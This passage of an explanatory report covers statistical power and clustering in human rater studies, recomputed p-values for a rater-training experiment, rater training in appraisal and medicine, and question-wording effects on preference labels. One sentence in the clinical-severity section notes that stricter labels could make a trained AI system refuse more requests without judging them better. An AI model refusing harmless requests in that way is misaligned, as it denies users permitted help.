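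Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, showed the same problem using real ratings. They drew artificial datasets from existing ones and tested whether they could tell two simulated AI models apart, one of which had 30% of its responses randomly altered. One source dataset contained 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the comparison of the models' accuracy had a p-value of 0.019 when the researchers drew new raters for each conversation, as though nobody had rated more than one. The p-value rose to 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations.

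The difference was larger for a dataset of social media comments that raters had judged for toxicity in batches of 20. Respecting the batches raised the budget needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. (The researchers tried only a few budgets, so the true increase could be anywhere between about twofold and tenfold.)

### More raters or more labels from each?

Collecting more labels from the same raters soon adds little information. Ten raters can provide the equivalent of at most 10/ICC independent labels, no matter how many they produce. That limit is 200 with an ICC of 0.05 and 100 with an ICC of 0.10. The table shows the smallest detectable shift for several ways of collecting labels.

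| Raters per group | Labels per rater | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 15 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 500 | 13 points | 18 points |
| 50 | 10 | 10 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 50 | 7 points | 9 points |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same ten people improves the study less than spreading the original 500 labels over 50 people.

Each new rater also has to take the course, however, and that costs money. If the course costs C and each label costs c, the most informative number of labels per rater for a fixed budget is

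m = √[(C / c) × (1 − ICC) / ICC]

Suppose the course takes 20 minutes and each label takes 12 seconds, so that C/c is 100. The best number of labels per rater is about 44 with an ICC of 0.05 and 30 with an ICC of 0.10. So 50 labels per rater was a reasonable choice for the training experiment, and the weakness was having only ten raters per group. A study that changes only the question has a shorter course and should use more raters with fewer labels each.

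Recent research on evaluating AI models also tends to favour more raters, though it addresses a different question. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues compared ways of splitting a fixed budget between more items and more ratings per item. In five datasets with categorical labels, adding ratings per item usually made comparisons more reliable than adding items, and a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough if each item had more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that as many as 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile within a fixed budget. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesisers for Indian languages, the ranking became stable only with 100 to 200 raters, and small differences between systems ranked next to each other were still uncertain.

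None of these numbers applies directly to an experiment on rater training. When researchers compare two AI models, the same raters can judge both, so differences between raters, such as how strict they are, partly cancel out. A rater who has learned to judge by regret can't become untrained again, so a training study has to compare different people and generally needs more of them.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two models. If raters prefer one model with probability 0.5 + δ, a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments to detect the preference with 90% power. For a true win rate of 56%, that is 731 judgments, or about 15 raters giving 50 each. Lee stresses that this is the best case because it assumes independent judgments. With an ICC of 0.05 and 50 judgments per rater, the study would need about 2,500 judgments from 50 raters.

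Lee also recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and planning the study around the result. That seems risky with a pilot this small. Even if the judgments are independent, a win rate of 56% in a pilot of 50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 70%, so the planned study could easily be several times too large or too small. It is safer to decide what size of shift would matter in practice and plan the study to detect it.

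### Recomputing the reported tests

For each experiment, the paper's appendix compares the groups' accuracies with Fisher's exact test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if every label in both groups had the same chance of matching the model. The researchers published the accuracies and, for the training and question experiments on the usual grid, the number of labels in each group, so we can check these p-values.

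In the same game, raters given partial return training were 75.5% accurate (375 of 497 labels), compared with 53.7% (254 of 473) for the control group. A normal approximation puts this difference at 7.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹², whereas the appendix reports 0.0012.

The table repeats this calculation for every accuracy comparison that the appendix reports as significant at this sample size. The last two columns show approximate p-values after allowing for clustering.

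| Experiment and target model | Reported | Independent labels | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game, partial return | 0.0012 | about 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Training, same game, regret | 0.0025 | about 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Training, new game, partial return | 0.049 | about 10⁻²⁰ | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Question, usual grid, partial return | 0.0157 | about 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

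(The paper doesn't give label counts for the new game. The percentages fit 496 labels in the trained group and 480 in the control group, and the exact numbers hardly matter with a gap this large.)

None of the four reported values matches the published percentages. The discrepancies go in both directions, so no single number of labels per group would remove them all. For partial return, the same-game test would need about 110 labels per group to produce its reported value, and the new-game test would need about 30. The test for regret training would need almost 900, far more than the raters gave. The two non-significant values, 0.942 for regret training in the new game and 0.7144 for the question about decision-making, roughly agree with the percentages.

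The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. Its summary table lists a paired Wilcoxon test for these accuracy comparisons, while the appendix describes Fisher's test. The table also marks partial return training in the new game as significant at the 1% level, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.049. Three of the percentages for regret don't correspond to a whole number of labels. For example, 68.8% of the control group's 473 labels would be 325.4. The fractions could arise if some labels earned partial credit or the test used slightly different totals, but neither would change the recomputed values much.

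The strongest results become much stronger under the recomputed tests and remain significant with either assumed ICC. For partial return training, the p-value would rise to 0.05 only if the ICC were about 0.22 in the same game or about 0.39 in the new game. With an ICC of 0.22, raters' underlying accuracies would have a standard deviation of more than 20 points, which is hard to believe of people who had all just learned the same simple rule.

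The evidence for regret training in the same game is much weaker. An ICC of only about 0.003 would raise the p-value above 0.05, so almost any difference between raters would make the result non-significant. The result for the question about immediate outcomes stays significant up to an ICC of about 0.025, which is still less than either assumed value. Both interventions may well work, but these experiments aren't good evidence that they do.

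The results without a significant effect are equally uncertain. In the new game, the group trained on regret was 0.3 points less accurate than the control group. With an ICC of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with regret training carrying over fairly well to a new game or making raters noticeably worse. Lee makes the same point about comparisons of AI models, where an inconclusive result often means the study was too small to find a difference.

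### Exaggerated and wrong-sign estimates

Small studies can also mislead when they do find a significant effect. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin (2014) proposed that, besides power, researchers calculate how much a significant estimate exaggerates the true effect on average (a type M error, for magnitude) and how often it has the wrong sign (a type S error).

Suppose a course truly raises accuracy by 5 points, and a study tests it with ten raters per group, 50 labels per rater and an ICC of 0.05. The standard error is about 5.4 points, so an estimate has to reach about 10.6 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true effect. About 15% of such studies would get a significant result. Their average estimate would be about 13 points, so a reader who sees only those studies will think the effect is more than two and a half times its true size.

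If the true effect is only 2 points, power falls to about 7%. The significant estimates are again around 13 points in size, and about one in seven has the wrong sign, so a study could find a significant harmful effect for a course that helps.

Ignoring the clustering lowers the significance threshold to about 5.7 points. Significant estimates are then less exaggerated, but many more of them come from noise. The 6.6-point estimate for regret training is barely above this lower threshold, so we should expect a larger replication to find a smaller effect. The gains of 22 and 26 points from partial return training are several standard errors above either threshold and probably aren't inflated much.

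### Why 500 pairs?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their sample size using the labels from the on-screen experiment. They split these labels into equal parts of various sizes and looked for the smallest size at which the influenced labels were always at least 100 times as likely under the target model as the control group's labels. This led them to 500 pairs, or ten raters at 50 pairs per session.

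The on-screen experiment had larger effects than the experiments it was used to plan. Displaying regret raised accuracy by about 20 points, while training raters to follow it raised accuracy by less than 7. The number of labels needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so an effect a third as large needs nine times as many. A sample large enough for the on-screen experiment was therefore probably too small for regret training, and much too small for a reworded question.

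A likelihood ratio of 100 is also less demanding than it sounds. If the rewards are on the same scale as in the coin example, switching one label to the option whose reward is 1 point higher multiplies the likelihood of the dataset by e, or about 2.7. Five such switches multiply it by about 148, so a difference of five labels out of 500 would pass. Two groups of ten people could easily differ by that much without any intervention. Requiring every part to pass makes the rule somewhat stricter, but the control group's 1,793 labels contain only three full parts of 500.

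The least visible problem is that the parts probably mixed many more raters than the new experiments would have. The on-screen control labels came from about 50 people. If the researchers split the labels at random, a part of 500 contained around ten labels from each person. With an ICC of 0.05, that part counts as about 345 independent labels, while 500 labels from ten people count as 145. The planning data therefore made 500 labels look more than twice as informative as they would be in the new experiments.

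All 500 pairs also came from a single map. This doesn't bias the comparison between groups, since every group labelled the same pairs, but the results could depend on where that map has its coins and roadblocks. Adding more pairs from the same map wouldn't rule this out.

### Exclusions after assignment

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start. If researchers then remove raters for reasons the intervention can affect, the remaining groups may differ even if the intervention has no effect on labels.

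The training experiment removed 1 of 11 people from the regret group and 9 of 19 from each of the other two groups. If all three groups had the same underlying rate of removal, differences this large would occur about 7% of the time, so chance is a plausible explanation.

In that case the comparison is roughly fair, because the removals left attentive people in the control group too. But if regret training helped people pass the comprehension test, the reported gain could be far too small. If the nine missing control raters had matched regret on 55% of pairs, the average for all 19 would have been about 62% instead of 68.8%, and the benefit of regret training would have been about 13 points, twice the reported gain. The 55% is invented, but the example shows that the exclusions could matter as much as the training.

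The exclusions in the question experiment were more even across the groups, but they removed 33 of 60 people, so the results describe the minority who passed. Nobody knows how many people failed in the on-screen experiment, because the researchers lost the excluded data through what they call a data management error.

Two of the exclusion rules make the results harder to interpret. The researchers set the pass mark for the comprehension test after looking at a histogram of the scores, aiming to keep standards high without losing too much data. They also removed anyone who ever preferred a van that hit a sheep, so a person's labels partly determined whether her labels counted. Every rater saw at least one such pair, and some may have seen several. This rule was stricter for sets with more of these pairs, because someone who clicks at random has an even chance of passing one but only a one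 in eight chance of passing three.

The researchers would do better to test comprehension of the game before assigning anyone to a group. They could then exclude as many people as they liked without unbalancing the groups, since the intervention would not have started. If they also want a check at the end, they should report the main result for everyone they assigned, with the filtered result beside it. A developer who can't identify careless raters in practice will care more about the unfiltered result.

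### How to analyse and plan such a study

The simplest way to account for the clustering is to summarize each rater's labels as one number, such as her accuracy under the target model. A training study then has 20 numbers, ten from each group. In a permutation test, the researcher calculates the difference between the group averages, then recalculates it for all 184,756 ways of dividing the 20 raters into two groups of ten. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test is valid whatever the ICC is, because it relies only on the random assignment.

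The test can be more sensitive if raters in different groups labelled the same batches. Replacement raters in these experiments labelled the same pairs as the person they replaced, so each batch of 50 probably had one rater in every group. The researcher can subtract the control rater's accuracy from the trained rater's for each batch, which removes differences in difficulty between batches. She then flips the signs of the ten differences in all 1,024 possible ways and compares the actual average with the averages this produces. With ten batches, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002, and with nine it is about 0.004. This analysis cannot produce a p-value such as 10⁻¹², which ten raters per group would be too few to justify.

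A mixed-effects model keeps the individual labels and estimates how much raters and pairs vary. It can extend the regression on differences in partial return (D_R) and state value (D_V):

log-odds of choosing segment 1 = (b₁ + u₁) × D_R + (b₂ + u₂) × D_V + G × (c₁ × D_R + c₂ × D_V) + v

As before, G is 1 for the trained group and 0 for the control group. The terms u₁ and u₂ vary by rater, so one person can care more about the van's final position than another. The term v varies by pair and accounts for clips that are more appealing than the two scores predict. The differences that matter between raters are in the weights. A separate intercept for each rater, which analysts often add first, would here mostly capture a habit of choosing the clip on one side of the screen. With ten raters per group, the model can estimate the spread of the weights only roughly, so it makes sense to report a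 permutation test as well.

Before collecting any data, researchers can find out what a design will detect by simulating it:

1. Take the actual pairs and calculate D_R and D_V for each.
2. Invent raters whose weights vary by a plausible amount, and shift the weights of the trained group by the smallest amount that would matter in practice.
3. Generate labels, apply the planned exclusion rule and run the planned test.
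4. Repeat this a thousand times and count the significant results, then do the same with no shift to check that the test gives about 5% false positives.

In simulation, the number of raters needed also depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Suppose that training changes 30% of labels on pairs where the two models disagree, always in favour of the target model, and has no effect on the rest. If the models disagree on 20% of pairs, overall accuracy rises by 6 points, and with an ICC of 0.05 the study needs about 63 raters per group. If they disagree on half of the pairs, accuracy rises by 15 points and about ten raters per group are enough. The reduction in raters would probably be smaller in practice, because raters also differ most on pairs where the models disagree, which would raise the ICC. Lee similarly found that differences between chatbots were easier to detect with a curated set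 of prompts than with open-ended questions from the public.

Researchers can then preregister the study, which means publicly recording the plan before they see the results. The plan should specify the number of raters, the pass mark, the main measure, the statistical test and what to do if they can't recruit enough raters. It should also name the main comparison, because with several interventions, two or three preference models and both loss and accuracy, some difference will probably be significant by chance.

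A larger study would not be very expensive. The training experiment paid $7.50 per person and kept 30 of the 49 people it recruited. At those rates, three groups of 39 usable raters would cost about $1,400 in fees, and three groups of 155 would cost about $5,700, even if the researchers paid everyone they later excluded. With an ICC of 0.10, a study with 39 raters per group could detect a shift of 10 points, and one with 155 per group could detect a shift of 5.

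## How well does rater training work in other kinds of judgment?

Employers and medical schools had trouble with inconsistent raters long before AI developers did. Two managers may score the same employee differently, as may two examiners watching the same student examine a patient. For more than forty years, researchers have tested ways to train these raters, mostly on tasks that involve judging far more than coins and roadblocks.

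### Frame-of-reference training

In *Rater training for performance appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) sorted training methods into four kinds. Rater error training teaches people about common mistakes, such as leniency (marking everyone too high) and halo (letting one good quality raise all the other marks). In behavioural observation training, people practise recording what someone does before judging it. Performance dimension training explains the separate qualities they will score.

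Frame-of-reference training adds a shared standard for each quality. A typical course for people who will score managers goes like this:

1. The trainer defines each dimension, such as leadership or sensitivity, and explains the scale.
2. The trainer describes what a manager does at each level of the scale.
3. Raters watch a recorded performance and score it.
4. They compare their scores, and the trainer gives them the experts' score and the reasons for it.

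The grid-world course had much the same structure, with a computed answer in place of the experts' score.

An early experiment compared accuracy training with error training, which warns raters about mistakes. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to one type of training, both or neither, and then had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy.

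Training can reduce halo without improving accuracy. Raters who learn that similar marks across dimensions are suspicious can spread their marks out, even for someone who is good at everything. Similarly, if a developer warns raters that people tend to prefer long replies, the raters may start choosing the shorter reply whether or not it is better. The labels would then show less bias towards length but be no better overall.

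Later reviews also favoured frame-of-reference training. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, report that Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis covered 29 comparative studies. They describe the benefits of all four methods as moderate, with frame-of-reference training improving accuracy the most. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with over four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. The size of the improvement depended on how accuracy was defined, and was largest for behavioural accuracy, which concerns what raters noticed and remembered, and for a measure called Borman's differential accuracy.

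Differential accuracy is the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores across the people she rates, calculated for each dimension. The following invented scores for three managers show how it differs from simple closeness to the experts:

| | Manager 1 | Manager 2 | Manager 3 | Average distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Rater A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
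| Rater B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Rater C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.33 |

Rater B's scores are closest to the experts' on average, but she cannot tell the managers apart. Rater A's scores correlate perfectly with the experts', although they are a point too high. If we asked all three raters which manager they preferred in each pair, only A would give the experts' answer every time. Differential accuracy therefore matters most for preference labels, and it is encouraging that training improved it more than most other measures.

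All of these measures are based on the assumption that the experts' scores are correct. Researchers usually get those scores by having a few experienced people rate a recording and then settle their differences. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with a particular panel, and if everyone on the panel overlooks something, successful training teaches raters to overlook it too.

Part of the benefit may come from practice rather than from the standard. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tried to separate the effects of the course's parts, using a more demanding control group than earlier researchers had. They found that practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback on those ratings improved it further. The lessons about the standard made raters agree more with each other, but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

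This is a reason to be careful with studies whose control group gets no practice, including the delivery grid experiments. In a stricter comparison, the control raters would have done the same 18 practice pairs without the rule or the feedback. This would probably change little for partial return, because practice alone doesn't lead raters to ignore the van's final position. For regret, practice alone might account for much of the small gain.

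### Trials with clinical examiners

The results from medicine are much less favourable. Vergis and colleagues found 14 prospective studies of doctors who rated trainees. None of the four studies of technical skills, such as suturing, found a benefit, and only four of the ten studies of other skills found one. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of examiners in staged clinical exams and also found inconsistent effects.

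Some of these null results are weak evidence. Only two of the 14 studies that Vergis and colleagues reviewed included a power calculation, and one of those two failed to recruit enough people. Two of the four studies on technical skills also used the same surgeons. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* apparently describes the same trial, in which 47 surgeons, some with frame-of-reference training and some without, rated trainees' suturing and knot tying. Agreement was somewhat higher among the trained surgeons, but not significantly.

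In a trial, Yeates and colleagues (2026), whose work Thampy and colleagues summarise, found that training had no significant effect on examiners' overall accuracy. They recruited 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. In a 35-minute session, the training group watched one excellent and one borderline performance, learned the agreed scores and the reasons for them, and discussed them. Both groups then scored two new performances, which actors had played from scripts written to be borderline and good.

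This trial had many raters who each made only two judgments, which is nearly the opposite of the grid experiments, and its null result is far more informative than theirs. The trial did find that training improved accuracy on the borderline performance and brought the most extreme examiners closer to the rest. These were secondary results and the main result was null, so they need confirmation. They make sense, though, because most examiners recognise a good performance without help, and training has more room to improve their judgment near the pass mark.

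The clinical studies measured three different things, which can move separately:

- **Agreement.** Newble and colleagues (1980) gave some of their 18 examiners no training, some a half-hour session, and the rest a further two hours of group analysis. When they all rated the same videos again two months later, training had not significantly improved agreement. By contrast, a four-day workshop that Holmboe and colleagues (2004) tested raised agreement for at least eight months, according to Vergis and colleagues, who considered it the only high-quality study in their review.
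- **Accuracy.** Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomly assigned 36 physical therapists to two 90-minute online sessions or to studying the scoring chart on their own. The trained group's scores were closer to the correct ones both straight afterwards and a month later. People who had been accurate before the training did not benefit.
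- **Severity.** Weitz and colleagues (2014) had 21 doctors score videos of 242 students, some after a 90-minute workshop. Training had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it made the doctors stricter.

Several other studies found that trained examiners gave lower marks or failed more students. We can't tell whether this is an improvement without knowing what the marks should have been.

Severity matters less for preference labels, because a strict rater who takes a point off both replies still chooses the same one. But developers also ask for absolute judgments, such as how harmful a request is on a 100-point scale. A course that only made raters stricter would lead them to mark more requests as harmful. A system trained on those labels might then refuse more often, even though the raters had become no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

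Studies without a control group tend to report much better results. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports that the intraclass correlation between raters' scores rose from 0.04 before training to 0.64 afterwards. A higher correlation means that more of the variation in scores comes from the performances and less from the raters. A rise this large is unlikely to be pure chance, but raters may have improved partly because they had used the form before. Without an untrained group that used it equally often, we can't tell how much the training contributed.

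### Why did examiners learn less than other raters?

One possible reason is that clinical examiners already have their own standards, whereas many appraisal experiments used students, who had rarely rated anyone. According to Thampy and colleagues, experienced examiners in hospital assessments may respond less to training, especially if the taught standard conflicts with their idea of competence.

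For *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (2025), Edwards, Yeates and colleagues interviewed 16 examiners who had scored a sample performance and compared their marks with an expert panel's. Some examiners adjusted to the panel's score, while others dismissed it, particularly if they found the panel's reasons unconvincing. Examiners who knew the panel's score before they watched also engaged less with the exercise. Edwards and colleagues point out that differences between examiners can be errors or legitimate disagreements between experts.

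A developer who hires doctors to compare medical advice should therefore expect more resistance than one who hires people with no relevant background. The raters on the delivery grid had no professional opinion about delivery vans, and even they agreed with the partial return rule only about half the time. They still applied it, perhaps because the question above each pair named the score. Examiners have to interpret words like "competent" for themselves, so they can more easily keep their old standard.

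Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of training and its effect. In one study, an hour of training brought most examiners close to the target score, but in another, marks varied more after three-hour workshops.

### Telling human text from machine text

Rating machine-generated text is closer to what AI developers need. Clark and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Untrained people did no better than guessing. The researchers then tried three quick forms of training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine text shown side by side. The best raised accuracy to only about 55%, and none improved it significantly across all three kinds of text.

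Every text in this task had a known source, so the trainers could give correct feedback, but they had no reliable sign of authorship to teach. On the delivery grid, a rater who forgets everything else can still add up coins, but no similar rule tells her who wrote a recipe. The training was also very short, so the result doesn't rule out learning from longer practice.

Later work suggests that some people can detect AI-generated text without special training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, had people judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were AI-generated. A majority vote of five frequent users got only one article wrong, although none of the five had received special training or feedback. Voting accounts for part of this success, because if five people are each right 90%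 of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99% of the time. Even so, these people were clearly far better than guessing.

The two results are compatible. The frequent users had probably spent many hours reading chatbot text, while Clark and colleagues gave people a brief lesson. The texts also came from different models. Both studies are now old by the field's standards. A sign that identifies one model's text may be missing from the next model's, so trained raters would need new examples whenever the model changes.

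Russell and colleagues found people who could already detect machine-generated text instead of teaching anyone to do it. AI developers also rely heavily on finding the right people, although they usually combine this with some teaching.

### How AI developers screen and train raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) is the best-known account. It describes how OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors for its work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. The researchers also graded applicants' replies to sensitive requests. Those who passed received written instructions and could ask the researchers questions during the project.

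The researchers also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to check whether people who had not produced the training data would like the model too. The screened raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons and the unscreened raters on 77.3%, so there is no sign that the test produced a group with unusually high agreement. But the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so these figures don't show that screening was useless.

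Developers have published much less about current practice. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. In the arrangement he describes, a developer buys labels from a data company, and the two agree on a long document of instructions, priorities and difficult cases. The company delivers the labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to throw away more of the data from these weeks than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

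During this process, raters may learn from feedback, the company may replace some of them, the company and the developer may rewrite the instructions, and the developer discards labels that look bad. If the data are better in week five than in week one, any of these changes could be responsible. A developer who credits the training may pay for it again on the next project, even if replacing two careless raters would have been enough.

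In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) writes that technical reports often justify their choices about raters only partially, or not at all. He says developers commonly check raters by comparing their labels with "gold" labels the developers wrote, or by measuring how much the raters agree with each other. The first check makes sense if raters are supposed to extend the developer's judgment to new cases. Neither is a good test of quality if raters are supposed to represent a varied public, because some disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.

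### Selecting raters and teaching them

Selecting raters and teaching them can both raise agreement, and the resulting labels may look identical. Suppose ten applicants care most about whether a reply is correct and ten care most about whether it is friendly. On pairs where the correct reply is less friendly, two applicants drawn at random agree 47% of the time. Agreement on these pairs rises to 100% if the developer hires only the first ten, or if she hires all twenty and teaches the second ten to put correctness first.

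Even a crude screening test can noticeably raise raters' agreement with the gold labels without teaching them anything. Suppose that a third of applicants match the gold labels on 60% of pairs in the long run, a third on 70% and a third on 80%. The developer tests everyone on 20 pairs and hires those who get at least 15 right. The three kinds of applicant pass with probabilities of 0.13, 0.42 and 0.80, so the average match rises from 70% among applicants to 75% among those hired. That gain is nearly as large as the one from regret training on the delivery grid.

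Once the project is under way, people hired because they already hold a standard will probably keep applying it to cases that the instructions don't mention, while people who learned it may go back to their own judgment when the reminders stop. But selection requires the developer in the second example to test more than two applicants for each one she hires. It also leaves people with other views out of the data, and she may never find out what they would have chosen.

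Many projects train all their raters and then remove those who fail a final quiz, which makes the effect of training especially hard to separate from the effect of selection. The remaining raters do well, but they might have passed the quiz without the training.

To separate the effect of selection from the effect of teaching, a developer could test all applicants before any training, then have those who pass and a random sample of those who fail label a trial batch. The effect of selection is the difference on that batch between those who passed and all applicants, with the sample weighted to represent everyone who failed. The developer could then randomly assign those who passed to take the course or to do the same amount of practice without it. The effect of teaching is the difference between the two groups' labels on new pairs. Without random assignment, the people who took the course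 might simply have been keener.

### Training without an agreed answer

Frame-of-reference training depends on feedback, which requires an answer that the trainer can defend. Some comparisons have one, such as Lambert's example of two replies to a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One reply follows the instruction and the other ignores it, so a trainer can easily show a rater her mistake. But a program can check this too, so the developer hardly needs raters for it.

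Training is more useful where experts can find the right answer, but only slowly. A doctor might spend an hour checking two pieces of medical advice, and raters could then learn what to look for from her verdict. Developers could also write scripted examples, as the clinical trials did. If they add a factual error to a sound reply, everyone who knows about the error can agree which version is better, and raters can practise finding such errors.

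Much of what preference labels record has no correct answer. In the relabelling study by de Langis and colleagues, a trainer who treated the original labels as correct would have marked about two in five of people's choices wrong, often on pairs where both choices were reasonable. People might eventually learn to predict the trainer's taste. Their labels would then match hers more often but contain less information about what anyone else prefers.

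Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into separate dimensions, which would help here. A developer could train raters to judge whether a reply is factually correct and leave them free to say which tone they like. The developer would need to collect the two judgments separately, because a trained rater who gives only one overall label still has to decide how much an error counts against a pleasant tone, and the training doesn't cover that.

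The developer also needs practice pairs on which experts really agree. She can have several experts label each pair independently and keep only the unanimous ones. If each expert were equally likely to choose either reply, three experts would still agree on a quarter of pairs by chance, and five on about 6%. But unanimous pairs are mostly easy ones, which raters would often have judged correctly without training. In the largest clinical trial, accuracy improved only on the borderline performance. The script had set the correct rating for that performance in advance, whereas a developer rarely knows the correct answer when two ordinary replies are almost equally good.

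## How do question wording and instructions change judgments of text?

Developers who can't train their raters can still change the questions they ask, and survey experiments show that changing even one verb can affect the answers. *Experiments in Wording Questions: II* (Rugg, 1941) describes a poll that asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 62% said it should not allow the speeches, but only 46% of the second group said it should forbid them. Leaving out the undecided, the figures are 75% and 54%. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and still found the asymmetry (*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 1981).

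The usual explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". People with strong views give the same answer to both questions. People with mild views don't want to forbid the speeches, because that sounds like attacking them, but they also don't want to allow them, because that sounds like supporting them.

On this account, the verb changes only how strongly people must disapprove of a speech before they answer against it. Suppose a woman's disapproval runs from 0 to 10, and she would "not allow" speeches above 4 but "forbid" only those above 6. She would neither allow nor forbid a speech at 5. If she compared it with a speech at 3, she would prefer the speech at 3 under either wording, because the comparison does not depend on where she draws the line. Preference labels should therefore be fairly safe from this kind of effect, as they are from raters who are merely strict.

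### Choosing and rejecting

Question wording can change the result of a comparison if it changes how much each quality counts. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus Rejecting*, asked 170 people to imagine deciding a custody case. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose the second parent, but when asked which should be denied custody, 55% also chose the second parent.

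Shafir proposed that people look for reasons to choose an option when choosing, and for reasons to reject one when rejecting. Suppose a bland chatbot reply has 2 points of good qualities and 2 of bad, and a bold one has 5 of each. If raters who are choosing give good qualities a weight of 0.6 and bad ones 0.4, the bold reply scores 1.0 and the bland one 0.4, so they choose the bold reply. If raters who are rejecting reverse the weights, the bold reply scores −1.0 and the bland one −0.4, so they reject the bold reply.

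Later attempts to repeat the result failed. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues gave the custody problem to 7,901 people. Slightly less than half chose the second parent under either question, with 45.5% awarding this parent custody and 47.6% denying it. In *Accentuation and Compatibility* (2021), Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed an effect like the original, two showed the opposite and four showed none.

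So asking raters for the worse reply instead of the better one won't necessarily favour the bland reply, but the two questions may not be interchangeable, because the effect may differ from one pair to another. Developers use both. Anthropic's raters picked the more harmful of two replies for its early harmlessness data and the more helpful one for its helpfulness data.

### Is the feature present, or does it break the rule?

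Developers often want to label whether something breaks a rule. They can ask raters that directly, or ask raters about the facts and apply the rule themselves. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared these methods in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* on four kinds of material, including photos of dogs, photos of clothing and online comments. Some raters answered factual questions, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without knowing about any rule. Others read a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats, and judged whether each item broke it.

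The factual answers implied more violations than the direct judgments did. The gap ranged from about 8 percentage points for clothing to about 20 for dogs. Models trained on the factual answers also predicted too many violations. People seem to become more lenient when they know they are applying a rule, perhaps because they consider what would happen to the owner.

If raters are equally lenient towards everything, this is another change in their threshold and would not affect a comparison. But a rater may excuse some things more readily than others. She might forgive a dog barking behind a fence but not one barking at a child, even if both look equally aggressive. Similarly, "Which reply contains more medical advice?" and "Which reply breaks the rule on medical advice more seriously?" could produce different labels for the same pair, because only the second question gives her a reason to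 consider whether the advice was justified.

### One task with five layouts

The layout of a task can change labels even if the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts of the same task. All raters read the same definitions and examples, then each judged up to 50 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Three raters judged each tweet in each layout, using the same 3,000 tweets throughout.

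| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

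Raters who saw everything on one screen reported the least hate speech and the least offensive language. That layout needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common in practice. Raters may feel finished with a tweet after ticking one box, whereas a separate screen for each question makes them answer both.

Order mattered too, though less consistently. In three of the four comparisons, raters applied a label less often when they judged that category second. The largest drop, from 59.0% to 54.4%, was for offensive language after a full round of hate speech judgments, which could be due to fatigue.

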